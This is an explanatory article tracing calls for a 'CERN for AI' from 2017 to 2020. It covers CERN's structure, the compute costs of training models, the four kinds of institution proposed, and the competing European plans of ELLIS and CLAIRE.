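# "CERN for AI": who has called for it since 2017, and what they meant

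## What CERN is and what advocates borrow from it

A "CERN for AI" is any proposed institution for artificial intelligence (AI) whose advocates compare it with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Scientists, campaigners and governments have used the phrase since 2017 for quite different things: a centre for open research, a stock of computing power for universities, a laboratory that studies how to keep AI under control, a single laboratory that builds the most capable systems. A reply beneath *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay against the idea, credits the Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, with a catalogue of 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that have used the label. (The writer drafted that reply with an AI model, so the count is best taken as a rough one.)

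### The laboratory near Geneva

CERN was founded at a time when Europe was losing physicists to the United States and no European country could match American research alone. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a multinational laboratory in December 1949, in a statement read out for him at a conference in Lausanne. Six months later, the American physicist Isidor Rabi brought a resolution to UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture. The Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi then did much of the work of winning over governments, according to an informal history by Seifert. Twelve European states signed the founding treaty in 1953, and it took effect on 29 September 1954, nearly five years after de Broglie's proposal.

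CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the organisation to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", bars it from work for military purposes and requires it to make its results generally available. Each member state has one vote in the governing Council, however much it contributes, and the budget needs a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting. Staff may not take instructions from any government.

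All member states help pay to build and run the laboratory, on a scale based on national income. Their contributions for 2026 total 1.232 billion Swiss francs, of which Germany pays about 20 per cent and Estonia less than 0.2 per cent, according to CERN's *Member States' Contributions*. In 2025 the member states supplied about 85 per cent of CERN's total revenue of 1.438 billion francs, according to its *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). States can leave. Yugoslavia and Spain both did in the 1960s, and Spain rejoined in 1983. The treaty allowed no state to give notice in its first seven years, and a state that gives notice remains a member until the end of the following financial year. CERN's *Our Member States* now lists 25 members and eleven associate members, including Brazil, India and Pakistan.

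CERN spends much of its budget on machines. The best known is the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border and the most powerful particle accelerator in the world. These machines last a long time, and the proton synchrotron that the treaty lists among CERN's programmes was still supplying beams to experiments in 2025.

Most of the scientists who use CERN do not work for it. It had about 2,500 staff in 2017, according to CERN's *Our People*, while figures from CERN (2025) add up to some 12,400 users at the end of 2024. The largest group, 2,101 people, came from institutes in the United States, which is not a member state, and 472 came from institutes in China. Users visit for a time and then return to the universities and laboratories that employ them. CERN builds the accelerators and pays part of the cost of the experiments, but the funding agencies of the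 participating countries cover most of it. Computing sites around the world help to process the data. In 2025 the two largest groups of experimenters, ATLAS and CMS, submitted 74 and 84 papers for publication.

CERN's machines are at one site but its people form a network, so advocates of either arrangement for AI can fairly cite it. Advocates also cite different features depending on their concerns. Those who want funding that outlasts an election point to CERN's treaty, those who worry about secrecy point to its duty to publish, and those who cannot afford enough chips point to its collider. Hoos and Irgens, two directors of the European laboratory confederation CAIRNE, list six attributes behind CERN's success, but few advocates ask for all six.

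### Why AI models need so much computing power

The collider comparison rests on how developers make AI models. A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between two units is a number called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers feed the network examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the network's performance. With text, the task is mostly to predict the next word.

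The first stage, pre-training, repeats this over billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. These chips, and the data centres that house them, are called compute. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the result with narrower sets of examples and with rewards for good answers.

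For most of the past decade, developers improved their models chiefly by using more weights, more data and more computation. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* cites the safety report's estimate that the largest training runs passed 10^26 operations in 2025, after exponential growth since 2012. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses an estimate of about 2 × 10^25 operations for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A leading chip of that time could perform at most 990 trillion operations a second, and in practice perhaps 30 per cent of that. One chip would need some 19 million hours to train GPT-4, and 10,000 chips would need about eleven weeks. At a rental price of $5.60 per chip per hour, the training would cost roughly $100 million. A run of 10^26 operations requires five times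 as much computation.

Sums like these put the largest models beyond a university's budget, much as an accelerator is beyond a physics department's. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* says that countries pooled money for CERN because the fixed costs exceeded what universities, and even some countries, could pay, and that they could share the cost of a large computing cluster for the same reason.

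The parallel is good up to a point, but no company competes with CERN to own the world's largest collider, whereas companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI infrastructure. By early 2026, developing one leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so CERN's annual income would cover only a handful of such systems. Chips also lose value as better ones appear, while an accelerator can serve for decades. An AI institution with CERN's budget could do a great deal of science, but it could not count on having the best machine in its field, which is what CERN is best known for.

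How much this matters depends on the work. Basic research studies how and why learning systems behave as they do, and whether quite different designs might do better. Much of it needs only small models, and it produces knowledge, which keeps its value when published. Safety research looks for ways to make advanced AI reliable, hard to misuse and possible to control. Researchers need to examine strong models for this, but they can do so by agreement with the companies that own them. Building a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, is largely engineering on a vast scale, and the product is the model itself.

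CERN's duty to publish suits the first kind of work very well and the last kind badly. Anyone with a model's weights can run it and remove its safeguards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers cannot recall weights once they have released them. The kinds of work also overlap, since a discovery about how models learn may make the next model more capable as well as easier to control. Wright's 2023 course paper, *CERN to CERN for AI*, complained that it was unclear whether the calls at the time aimed at safety or capability, and warned that the comparison with CERN could give a false sense that we know how to build the institution.

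### Five questions for any "CERN for AI"

Suppose that two people, Marta and Jonas, sign the same petition for a CERN for AI. Marta, who teaches computer science, wants a campus where several hundred researchers from any country, including China, spend a year or two on open problems and publish everything, including the weights of the models they train. Jonas, who used to work on arms control, wants a guarded site where a group of allied governments trains the world's most capable model and keeps its weights secret, so that companies stop racing one another to build it. Both can defend the comparison to CERN, Marta by citing its visiting researchers and published papers, and Jonas by citing its pooled funding and single large machine. But no government could give them both what they want, because publishing the weights would defeat the purpose of guarding them, and Jonas's entry rules would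 exclude many of the researchers Marta hopes to host.

Five questions would have revealed the disagreement before either of them signed. They are similar to the questions that GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, put to a panel on the subject, and each has a fairly clear answer in CERN's own case.

1. What is the institution for? CERN exists for fundamental physics. An AI institution might produce knowledge, give outsiders access to chips, make AI safer or build a model that people use, and its budget will look very different in each case.
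2. Who belongs to it? CERN's members are states, at first all European, though scientists from many other countries take part. For AI the candidates include the European Union, a club of democracies, or every willing country with the United States and China among them. Advocates must also decide what to do about companies, which have no seat on CERN's Council but hold much of the talent and most of the chips in AI.
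3. Is it one site or a network? CERN had to put its accelerators somewhere. AI researchers can use a data centre from another continent, so the case for a single campus has to rest on something else, such as the value of having people in the same building or the need to guard what is inside it.
4. What does it own? CERN has its own staff and accelerators, while thousands of its users are on the payroll of other institutions. An AI institution could employ researchers and rent its compute, or own compute and employ hardly any researchers. It could also own models, for which physics has no real equivalent.
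5. Are its results open? At CERN they are, by treaty. In AI the word covers several things that an institution can release separately: papers, computer code, training data and weights.

### Four institutions under one name

The answers tend to fall into four patterns. Marta wants one of these, a research hub, which is a place or network where scientists work together on open, basic questions about AI. It depends on its people, and its compute supports their work. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) describes one call of this type, for scientists from many disciplines to do ambitious foundational research whose results the whole world could share.

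A compute pool is shared, publicly supported computing power that outside researchers or firms can use. It does not need its own research programme, because its users bring their own questions, and it may well be a network. ICAIN, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) presents as a "CERN for AI", is mostly a compute pool. It is a decentralised international network whose partners pool compute, data and talent. A compute pool corresponds to CERN's collider, and the comparison holds well for access. It holds less well for purpose, because physicists can use a collider for little except physics, while a firm can use a cluster of chips to build almost any product.

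A safety laboratory studies how to make advanced AI reliable and controllable, whether or not it trains frontier models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes one with substantial compute and engineers of its own, which would recruit leading experts from around the world and get access to models through agreements with the companies that develop them. Those agreements would cost less than training rival models, but the laboratory would depend on the companies' goodwill unless governments could compel them to cooperate.

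A frontier laboratory trains frontier models itself. Jonas wants the most demanding form of this. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a similar project, an international facility that would centralize the training of frontier models. Advocates of a frontier laboratory can have opposite motives, since one government may want to catch up with American companies and another to slow everyone down. An institution that trained the strongest models in order to study them in secure conditions would be both a safety laboratory and a frontier laboratory. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* sorts the proposals slightly differently, by technical objective, and puts applications for the public good in a separate class. A proposal can fit more than one class under any scheme, and *The RAISE trilemma*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, warns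 that a European initiative without a focus could become "everything and nothing at once".

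## 2017 to 2019: an international mission for basic research

In June 2017, at the AI for Good summit in Geneva, Gary Marcus, a professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, made the earliest call on record for an AI institution like CERN. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, organised the three-day meeting with the XPRIZE Foundation, an American body that runs innovation prizes. About 500 people attended from governments, companies, universities and UN agencies, and ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Report* lists CERN among the participants.

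Many speakers talked about what AI could already do for poor or sick people, such as forecasting cholera outbreaks. Marcus told the summit that "strong" AI, meaning AI as general as human intelligence, was much further off than many believed. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the field's leading method, said much the same about human-level AI. Marcus also made a more unusual argument, according to TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017). He said that perhaps no existing approach to research could efficiently produce the next generation of AI, and that the world needed a global collaboration like nearby CERN.

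He set out the full case on 29 July in a New York Times essay, "Artificial Intelligence Is Stuck. Here's How to Move It Forward", which the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted.

### Marcus's argument

Marcus began with the weaknesses of deep learning, which trains networks with many layers of simple units. He granted that it was good at classifying things. A system could tell dog breeds apart, but the same kind of system might take a pattern of yellow and black stripes for a school bus. In Geneva he described an app on his phone that had mistaken a water bottle for a pen. He wrote that no system could read a story and summarise it, and that nobody had designed a machine that read as reliably as a sixth grader, a child of eleven or twelve.

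Marcus attributed these failures to missing knowledge. Deep learning worked from the bottom up, starting with raw information such as pixels, but it lacked top-down knowledge, meaning a model of the world and how it works. One of his examples was his three-year-old daughter, who had climbed out of a café chair by sliding backwards through the gap between the seat and the back. She had never seen anyone do this, and she managed it without trial and error. He supposed that she had a rough theory of her own body and of how one object passes through another. He concluded that AI needed a new approach that gave both kinds of knowledge equal weight. At the summit he added that some of the knowledge should be innate, as he believed it is in people.

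Machine reading was his example of how much work this would take. He divided it into three parts: analysing the sentence, connecting its content with other knowledge, and inferring what the writer left out. To understand "Ana looked out of the window and put the umbrella back," a machine has to work out that Ana did both things, connect umbrellas with rain, and conclude that it was probably dry outside.

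Marcus wrote that each part was a lifetime's work for a single university laboratory. Companies such as Google and Facebook had more resources, but their concern with quarterly results led them to work on narrow problems, such as placing advertisements or screening videos for offensive content. He doubted that such work would lead to major breakthroughs. Even Google Translate, he wrote, did not understand what it translated. Marcus knew both university and company laboratories, since he had also founded Geometric Intelligence, a start-up that Uber had recently bought.

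Marcus therefore turned to CERN as a model. He envied it for its thousands of scientists and billions of dollars, but also for its tightly defined projects, such as the search for the Higgs boson, and its habit of sharing results with the world. He described OpenAI, which then had about 50 staff, as one of the largest "open" efforts in AI but tiny by comparison. He wrote that an international mission to teach machines to read could change the world for the better, especially if it made AI a public good. In Geneva he had warned that AI was on course to be owned by "one corporation or eight individuals".

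Marcus's research hub would have a much narrower purpose than most, with all its scientists working on one problem. On Marta's campus, researchers would choose their own open problems. Marcus's model was CERN's large experiments, which bring thousands of people together around a single question, and he said little about treaties, votes or member states.

His argument also depends on the assumption, which he did not defend, that reading consists of parts that different specialists must solve and then join together. If that is true, the field is short of people who can work together for a long time, and a large collaboration is a sensible response. But if one method can learn all the parts at once, a mission needs a different justification.

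### A CERN without a collider

Marcus raised the idea again in a working session on collaboration. Robert Opp, who directed innovation at the UN's World Food Programme, asked who would pay for it and whether a government agency would have to invest. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that such an institution did not need immense spending on equipment. Marcus agreed, Kenny (2017) reported a few days later in *Panellists At UN*.

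The remark makes Opp's question easier to answer. If the mission employed 1,000 researchers, and each cost 200,000 Swiss francs a year, including an office and an ordinary computing budget, the total would be 200 million francs a year. That is about a sixth of what CERN's member states now contribute, and a rich country could afford it alone.

But this also removes the best-known reason for having a CERN, which is to share the cost of expensive machines. A mission to teach computers to read, using modest equipment, might still need the support of many countries to attract researchers from everywhere and to stop any one government from keeping the results to itself. Those are good reasons, but it is harder to persuade a finance ministry with them than with the need to share costs.

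Others at the summit proposed alternatives to Marcus's idea. Robert Kirkpatrick of UN Global Pulse, the UN's data initiative, suggested a global fund for AI projects that serve the most vulnerable people. Lynne Parker of the University of Tennessee wanted a not-for-profit agency of experts to advise developing countries, and Lan Xue of Tsinghua University called for a global knowledge alliance. All three would have been easier to start than a new CERN.

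### Who used the phrase first

Marcus has the best claim to the idea, but perhaps not to the phrase "CERN for AI". ITU records him as suggesting "something like CERN as a model for AI", and the exact phrase doesn't appear in the Times essay. It appears in ITU's list of strategies from the session on collaboration, in brackets after a call to build institutions. Two XPRIZE staff, Marie-Jose Bahnam and Paul Bunje, were the session's moderators and rapporteurs, so the phrase may well be a note-taker's shorthand. Kenny, writing on 13 June, has "an institution like CERN for AI", where "for AI" seems to describe the institution rather than form a name with "CERN".

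Later writers credit Marcus. Stix (2021), a survey of European AI policy, lists a "CERN for AI" among proposals for joint laboratories, traces the call to him alone and gives its status as "unclear". A note at the end of Marcus's 2023 piece, *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI*, also dates his first proposal to 2017. *CERN for AI*, by CLAIRE, the European confederation of AI laboratories that later adopted the phrase, lists 26 articles and reports that have used the idea. The two oldest are ITU's report and the Times essay. An earlier use may still turn up, because the comparison with CERN is easy to make and CLAIRE's list is an advocate's reading list rather than a search of the archives.

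Marcus had asked for a global collaboration, and he praised CERN for not restricting its results to a single country or corporation. Stix described his proposal as a pan-European organisation with funding on CERN's scale and the support of most European Union member states. The difference matters for membership, because a European institution could exclude the United States and China, where most of the large AI companies were.

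### What happened to machine reading

Marcus was wrong about who would teach machines to read, and how. *Attention Is All You Need*, posted on 12 June 2017, three days after the summit closed, introduced a network design called the transformer. Most of the researchers behind it worked at Google. They tested the transformer on translation, the task Marcus used a few weeks later to show how little companies' systems understood. Over the following years, companies trained larger and larger transformers on more and more text, mostly to predict the next word.

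Marcus's three parts turned out not to need separate solutions. A network predicting the last word of "Ana put the umbrella back, because outside it was dry" will be right more often if its weights have captured something of the grammar, of what umbrellas are for and of the inference that connects the two. Billions of such predictions push the weights in that direction, and a larger network has room to capture more. So the bottom-up method acquired a good deal of what Marcus had called top-down knowledge.

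By late 2026, AI models can summarise a long contract or scientific paper and answer questions about what it implies, which is far beyond a sixth grader. They are less robust than this suggests, because a model that handles a hard passage well may still misreport an easy one. Marcus could fairly reply that such errors show these systems lack a dependable model of the world, and researchers still argue about what they understand. But the test he set in the Times was practical, and companies have passed it on ability, though not always on reliability.

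Marcus's remark about equipment has also held up poorly. OpenAI, which he had called tiny, released GPT-4 less than six years after his essay, and training it took far more computing than a university could afford. He was right that university laboratories were too small, but they came to lack chips above all. His warning about ownership has held up best, since a few companies now own the most capable models and decide who may use them.

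His reading mission would probably have started late. If it had taken as long to set up as CERN did, the mission he proposed in June 2017 would have opened in the spring of 2022, about eight months before ChatGPT was released.

The mission might also have followed the wrong plan. A tightly defined project works well when scientists know what they are looking for, as physicists did with the Higgs boson, which theorists had predicted in 1964. AI researchers in 2017 had no similar agreement about what to look for. A mission that had hired specialists in grammar, knowledge and inference could have spent years joining components that a single large network would soon make unnecessary. A well-run mission might have backed several methods at once, and whatever it found would have belonged to everyone. The case for public ownership does not depend on Marcus's view of deep learning, and others soon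 argued for public ownership without adopting much of that view.

### Hill's shared platform

In May 2018 the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, published Steven Hill's essay *Why we need a CERN for AI* as part of its project on the ethics of algorithms. Hill (2018) repeated Marcus's account of small university laboratories and narrow company ones, often in Marcus's own words, but criticised companies more sharply. Where Marcus had said there was nothing wrong with research on advertising, Hill described Facebook's use of personal data to predict which advertisements would work on each user. He also recalled the €2.4 billion fine that the European Commission had imposed on Google over its search results.

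Hill also cited rivalry between states. The Chinese company Alibaba alone was investing $15 billion in AI and quantum computing, more than eight times the €1.5 billion that the European Commission had just announced for AI. Hill feared that governments and companies would guard their research as military or trade secrets, and he presented a CERN for AI as the alternative to an arms race.

Hill described an international consortium for pure AI science, in which researchers from many fields would agree on common methods, algorithms and data. It would build a basic architecture that smaller laboratories could connect to. For this idea he drew on Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, who thought that research groups were working in isolation and wanted an open platform to link them. Slusallek himself compared the idea to the Human Genome Project, in which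 laboratories around the world worked on one shared task.

So the mission to teach machines to read had become a platform for AI research of every kind. This made the idea easier to support, because nobody had to accept Marcus's view of what was wrong with deep learning. It also made success harder to judge, because a general platform can run for years without a specific goal, such as machine reading, to test it against.

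Hill called the proposal "very hands-on and practical", but he gave no budget, site or list of members. He also did not explain how pure science in the public interest would fit with Slusallek's wish to pass results to industry and encourage spin-off companies. CERN does both to some extent, and it gave the World Wide Web away. But an AI platform would give its results to the companies whose power Hill was complaining about, which would be better placed than anyone else to use them.

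### India's "People's AI"

NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, was the first government body to take up the idea. Its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2018 discussion paper, credits Marcus with the idea and quotes the passage from the Times about his envy of physicists. The paper then proposes that India take the lead in creating a global public research institution, the "People's AI", for the good of humanity. The executive summary describes this as a supranational agency for the "big, audacious problems of AI".

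Governments and large American and Chinese technology companies would share the cost. NITI Aayog would coordinate the initial funding and help arrange staff and computing resources. The paper's answer to where the centre should be is "Nowhere and everywhere", because CERN needed a place for its collider but AI research could go on in many countries at once. Suggested topics included general AI, methods for explaining a model's decisions, the protection of personal data, ethics, and applications in health, education and farming.

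This was a network with a very wide purpose, and it shared the weakness of Russell's cheap CERN. The paper explains that most of CERN's budget goes on installations too expensive for a single country, but the institution it proposes has none. The part of the strategy that most resembled a collider was a national computing facility that NITI Aayog wanted to build, with a capacity of 100 "AI petaflops" and modelled on one in Japan. NITI Aayog treated this as a separate project for Indian users.

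The plan for company money also fits poorly with Marcus's reason for wanting a public institution, which was that he distrusted companies' priorities. Firms that paid for a People's AI would presumably want some say in its research or early access to its results. NITI Aayog left both the funding and the mandate for later discussion.

As evidence that India could lead, the paper cites its role in the International Solar Alliance and its target of 100 gigawatts of solar power by 2022, of which it had installed 20. This shows diplomatic ambition, but NITI Aayog itself described Indian AI research as "still in its infancy". India's needs were a better argument, because farmers and patients in poor countries were unlikely to be an American company's first concern, and India could test systems for them on a very large scale.

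### A neutral hub in Switzerland

In March 2019 Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Andreas Wenger of ETH Zurich, a technical university, proposed an international hub for basic AI research in Switzerland. Like Hill, they worried about a technology race and the concentration of AI in a few companies, but they wrote as security policy specialists. They argued that countries that fell behind would come to depend on foreign firms for their economies and on foreign governments for their political choices. They also pointed out that machine learning systems could cause accidents their designers had not foreseen, and that companies had to weigh safety against the wish to deploy quickly.

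Their hub would give leading AI specialists from around the world an attractive place to work. It would also study and help manage the technical and social risks of AI, contribute to norms and good practice, and train researchers. Scientists there could work together on applications for particular global problems.

The case for Switzerland rested on its neutrality and stability, its strong technical universities and its experience of bringing governments and other parties together. A Chinese and an American researcher might both be able to work in Zurich or Geneva when neither could easily work in the other's country. CERN served a similar purpose during the Cold War. The version of the article that Diplomatic Courier republished in June 2019 does not mention CERN, even though the laboratory is partly in Switzerland, so the hub belongs with the other proposals more because of its design than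 its name.

Fischer and Wenger's proposal gives more attention to risk than any other from these years. They worried about what would happen if people relied on AI too soon, whereas Marcus worried that it was not good enough. Their hub would still have done basic research, with no power to inspect companies and no plan to train the largest models. Its influence would have depended on the quality of the researchers it could attract, but the best could earn far more at the companies whose dominance the hub was meant to balance. The article does not say what the hub would offer them instead, or who would pay for it, which Opp had asked in Geneva.

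## 2018 to 2020: European researchers disagree over a central hub

On 8 January 2018 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published Philipp Slusallek's article "Artificial Intelligence and Digital Reality: Do we need a CERN for AI?" on its online forum. Slusallek, whose open platform Hill described that May, was a scientific director at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). His article is the oldest item on CLAIRE's reading list with "CERN for AI" in its title. In February he gave a talk with almost the same title. By then the CERN for AI was a planned European Union research project, and he put its cost at €100 million a year for ten years.

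### Slusallek's flagship

Slusallek's slides for that talk, *Artificial Intelligence & Digital Reality*, started with self-driving cars. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had recently trained a program to master the board game Go by playing against itself, which was possible because Go has simple rules and a computer can play out any number of games. Street traffic has no such simple rules. A car must brake for a child who runs into the road, but this happens so rarely that recordings of ordinary driving contain too few examples to learn from.

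He proposed producing the missing examples in a simulator. One research group might model how pedestrians move, and another how streets look at night. Software would combine these partial models into scenes, vary each scene in many ways and turn it into the images a car's sensors would record. The driving system would learn from these images. Engineers would then compare its behaviour with real tests, correct the models and repeat the process.

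The shared platform would join these pieces, which Slusallek called "largely islands", much as Marcus had wanted specialists to join the parts of a reading machine. The reasoning has proved sounder for cars than for reading machines. Simulation became a normal part of developing cars, though companies mostly built their own simulators.

Slusallek called the project "Humane AI", with "CERN for AI" as an alias. It was to be a flagship, the EU's largest kind of research grant, worth about €1 billion over a decade to a consortium of research institutions and firms. The consortium would develop AI that extends people's abilities instead of replacing them, and that can explain itself. The grant would come to about €100 million a year, more than twice the 2017 budget of DFKI, which called itself the largest AI research centre in the world, but only about a tenth of CERN's budget. Slusallek borrowed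 little from CERN beyond the practice of organising many laboratories around shared work. Unlike CERN, a flagship has no member states, and its funding ends after ten years.

In *A European Vision for AI*, Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek listed Humane AI among the efforts they hoped to unite. Humane AI was then in the second round of the competition, alongside candidates for robotics and language technology. It received about €1 million in 2019 to prepare a full proposal, but the Commission abandoned its plans for new flagships that year, and the ten-year project never began.

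The "AI-on-demand platform", which Slusallek had listed as a first step, did go ahead. It was an online collection of algorithms, tools and advice, largely for businesses with little knowledge of AI. According to Stix, a consortium of 79 partners led by the French company Thales won the €20 million contract, which was a fiftieth of the flagship's price.

### Two plans for European laboratories

In April 2018 a group of machine-learning researchers published the ELLIS open letter, *Initiative to establish a European Lab for Learning & Intelligent Systems*. Its leading proponents included Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. On 18 June, Slusallek, Holger Hoos of Leiden University and Morten Irgens of Oslo Metropolitan University launched the confederation CLAIRE with 600 signatures. CLAIRE acknowledges that the ELLIS letter partly inspired it.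 Its founders called CLAIRE a distributed "CERN for AI", while ELLIS took the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) as its model.

| | ELLIS letter | Hoos and colleagues for CLAIRE |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Machine learning and closely related areas | Every branch of AI |
| Sites | Several laboratories at leading academic centres | A network, regional centres of excellence and one central hub |
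| Researchers | Permanent and tenure-track posts, plus part-time fellows | Visitors at the hub, which has no permanent scientists |
| Legal form | Intergovernmental organisation | Left open |
| Cost | About €100 million of infrastructure per laboratory, and an annual budget rising to €30 million over ten years | About ten times a flagship, for at least ten years |

In a short summary of its plan, CLAIRE put the total cost in the same range as CERN's. Ten flagships would cost about €1 billion a year, compared with the €100 million that Slusallek had proposed in February. The EU, national governments and industry would all contribute. ELLIS's total cost depended on how many countries joined. Five laboratories would have cost €500 million for infrastructure and eventually €150 million a year. ELLIS would have needed more than 30 laboratories to cost as much as CLAIRE.

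### Permanent jobs or temporary visits

Both groups worried about losing researchers to American companies, but disagreed about how to keep them in Europe. ELLIS wrote that AI research had no shortage of funding but had trouble attracting outstanding researchers. Most European universities could not compete with companies, which paid more and allowed a good deal of freedom. So ELLIS wanted to offer posts as attractive as a directorship at a Max Planck institute, which is among the best jobs in European science. Committees of researchers from other countries would choose the fellows, so that nobody would face pressure from colleagues to appoint a local favourite. The host country would pay for the laboratory and provide housing and childcare for visitors.

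CLAIRE's founders thought Europe's research was too fragmented. They wanted scientists to keep their existing jobs and come together for limited periods. They compared the hub to an extended version of Dagstuhl, a German centre where computer scientists meet for seminars and workshops. Researchers from across the network would visit, work together and take home what they had learned. The hub's permanent employees would be programmers, technicians and other support staff.

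Suppose Marta, who wanted a campus for open research, teaches in Lisbon. Under ELLIS's plan, she could win a permanent post in a city such as Tübingen or Paris if she worked on machine learning and was good enough. If she didn't get one, she might become a part-time fellow and spend at least one month a year at an ELLIS laboratory. Under CLAIRE's plan, she would keep her job in Lisbon, whatever branch of AI she studied, and perhaps spend three months a year at the hub.

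If Google then offered Marta a job, ELLIS would have the better chance of keeping her in Europe, because it could offer her a new career. CLAIRE could offer grants, equipment and good colleagues, but her salary would still come from Lisbon. But if she moved to ELLIS in Tübingen, Lisbon would lose her almost as surely as if she had gone to Google. CLAIRE's founders had designed their hub to avoid this. CLAIRE's *A European Vision for AI*, a web page with the same title as the founding document, promises that the hub will not be "an elitist AI institute with permanent scientific staff". This reads like a dig at ELLIS, which said openly that it would recruit only the best.

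### Where CLAIRE differed from CERN

Hoos and colleagues took three ideas from CERN: laboratories across Europe would agree on research questions together, a central facility would support them, and the common name would become a trademark for good European research. They valued the trademark highly because a physicist from a small university gains attention by working at CERN and still gets credit for the work. In DFKI's *600 Experts in Artificial Intelligence Sign a Letter Calling for European Action*, Slusallek called CERN "an excellent model" and said that researchers all over Europe and the world would do the core research.

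They also said CLAIRE would be more distributed than CERN, since AI depended less on a single experimental facility, and would work much more closely with industry so that companies could use new results quickly.

Another difference, which went unmentioned, is that CERN was set up by treaty, whereas CLAIRE's founders deliberately left organisation and financing for later. CLAIRE used CERN's name and wanted visiting researchers and central machines like CERN's. ELLIS avoided the name but asked for an intergovernmental organisation, which is CERN's legal form. ELLIS's model was EMBL, which has laboratories in several countries and was conceived in the 1960s by biologists inspired by CERN.

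The legal form probably mattered more than either group's supporters realised. Visiting scientists at CERN can plan an experiment many years ahead only because governments have promised to run the accelerator. A hub that relied on EU grants would have had to justify its existence every few years. ELLIS understood this and asked in its letter for a long-term funding commitment. But it also asked to start in 2018, with France and Germany at the core, which left no time to negotiate a treaty.

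### "Google-scale" computing

The main facility in CLAIRE's planned hub was a data centre that CLAIRE described as "Google-scale". The hub would also have robotics laboratories, a store of datasets, and places to test self-driving vehicles, farm machines and automated experiments. CLAIRE never said how many chips "Google-scale" meant. It came closest to a definition in its founding document, where Hoos and colleagues wrote that the network's infrastructure should support research that could compete with that of large private companies.

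CLAIRE could not have come close to affording what the phrase literally described. Google's parent company spent about $25 billion on buildings and equipment in 2018, some 20 times the annual budget CLAIRE wanted, which also had to cover fellowships and research projects. But for a few hundred million euros, the hub could realistically have given academics as much computing power as one of Google's research teams used for its experiments.

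ELLIS and CLAIRE disagreed about laboratories, careers and the proper scope of AI, but they agreed that Europe needed more compute. In late June 2018, days after its launch, CLAIRE announced that supporters of both groups would press for common infrastructure, including computing "at Google scale". They said that machine learning, robotics and automated reasoning all depended on it.

ELLIS gave funding figures the following April, after a meeting with the leader of the German state of Baden-Württemberg. *Leading European AI scientists issue a call to action* (2019) warned that a lack of computing capacity was limiting the influence of European research. It asked a country the size of Germany to invest €25 million that year, and Europe as a whole about €100 million, with more to follow. ELLIS wanted governments to allocate the money quickly, perhaps based on researchers' publication records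 at leading conferences. The request looks small now, because one training run of GPT-4 cost about as much as ELLIS sought for all of Europe.

The best argument for a central data centre, which neither group made, is that chips training a model must keep exchanging updates to its weights, which requires very fast connections. Ten thousand chips in one building can therefore train a model that 20 scattered clusters of 500 chips would struggle to train together. This hardly mattered in 2018, when most academic experiments still fitted into a small cluster and a country could reasonably buy machines for its own laboratories, but it became important once models had grown. The argument applies only to the chips, because researchers can use them remotely. Bringing the researchers together needs a separate justification, such as equipment that cannot be used remotely or the value of meeting in person.

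CLAIRE, the most persistent advocate of a "CERN for AI", wanted both a research hub and a compute pool from the start, more than four years before ChatGPT appeared. The chips were meant to serve researchers, and CLAIRE did not propose using them to build one leading model.

### A quarrel about methods

The disagreement over a central hub was partly about what AI is. CLAIRE, whose slogan was "all of AI, all of Europe", covered machine learning as well as fields such as planning and knowledge representation, in which people write down knowledge and rules for a machine to reason with. Luc De Raedt, a computer scientist at KU Leuven, supported CLAIRE because he thought it was an illusion that deep learning would solve all of AI. In DFKI's announcement, he likened a narrow focus to expecting the invention of rubber tyres to lead to better engines. He argued that a self-driving car must reason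 about traffic regulations as well as learn, because it has to obey them.

ELLIS took the opposite view. In a position paper of about 2020, it credited machine learning with virtually all the recent dramatic progress and complained that the Commission's expert group on AI was biased towards "classical rule-based AI". By CLAIRE's own count, ten of that group's 52 members supported CLAIRE.

The success of large transformers later showed that ELLIS was closer to right about where progress would come from. De Raedt's point about traffic rules is still fair for machines that must be reliable, and developers can combine a learned model with explicit rules. But like Marcus's mission, a hub that divided its budget evenly among the branches of AI would have risked funding methods that large networks soon overtook.

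Whether to build a central hub was a separate question from how many branches of AI to cover. A government could have built a central laboratory for machine learning alone, or a network that covered every branch. The two questions became linked because the people who wanted to cover many branches also wanted a meeting place. If Europe had built the hub with a "Google-scale" data centre, machine learning researchers would probably have been its heaviest users.

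### The Commission's lighthouse

On 19 February 2020 the European Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* for public consultation. It estimated that Europe had invested about €3.2 billion in AI in 2016, compared with €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia. The Commission wrote that Europe's research centres were too fragmented, with none large enough to compete with the world's leading institutes, and that Europe needed a "lighthouse centre of research, innovation and expertise" to coordinate their work and attract investment and talent.

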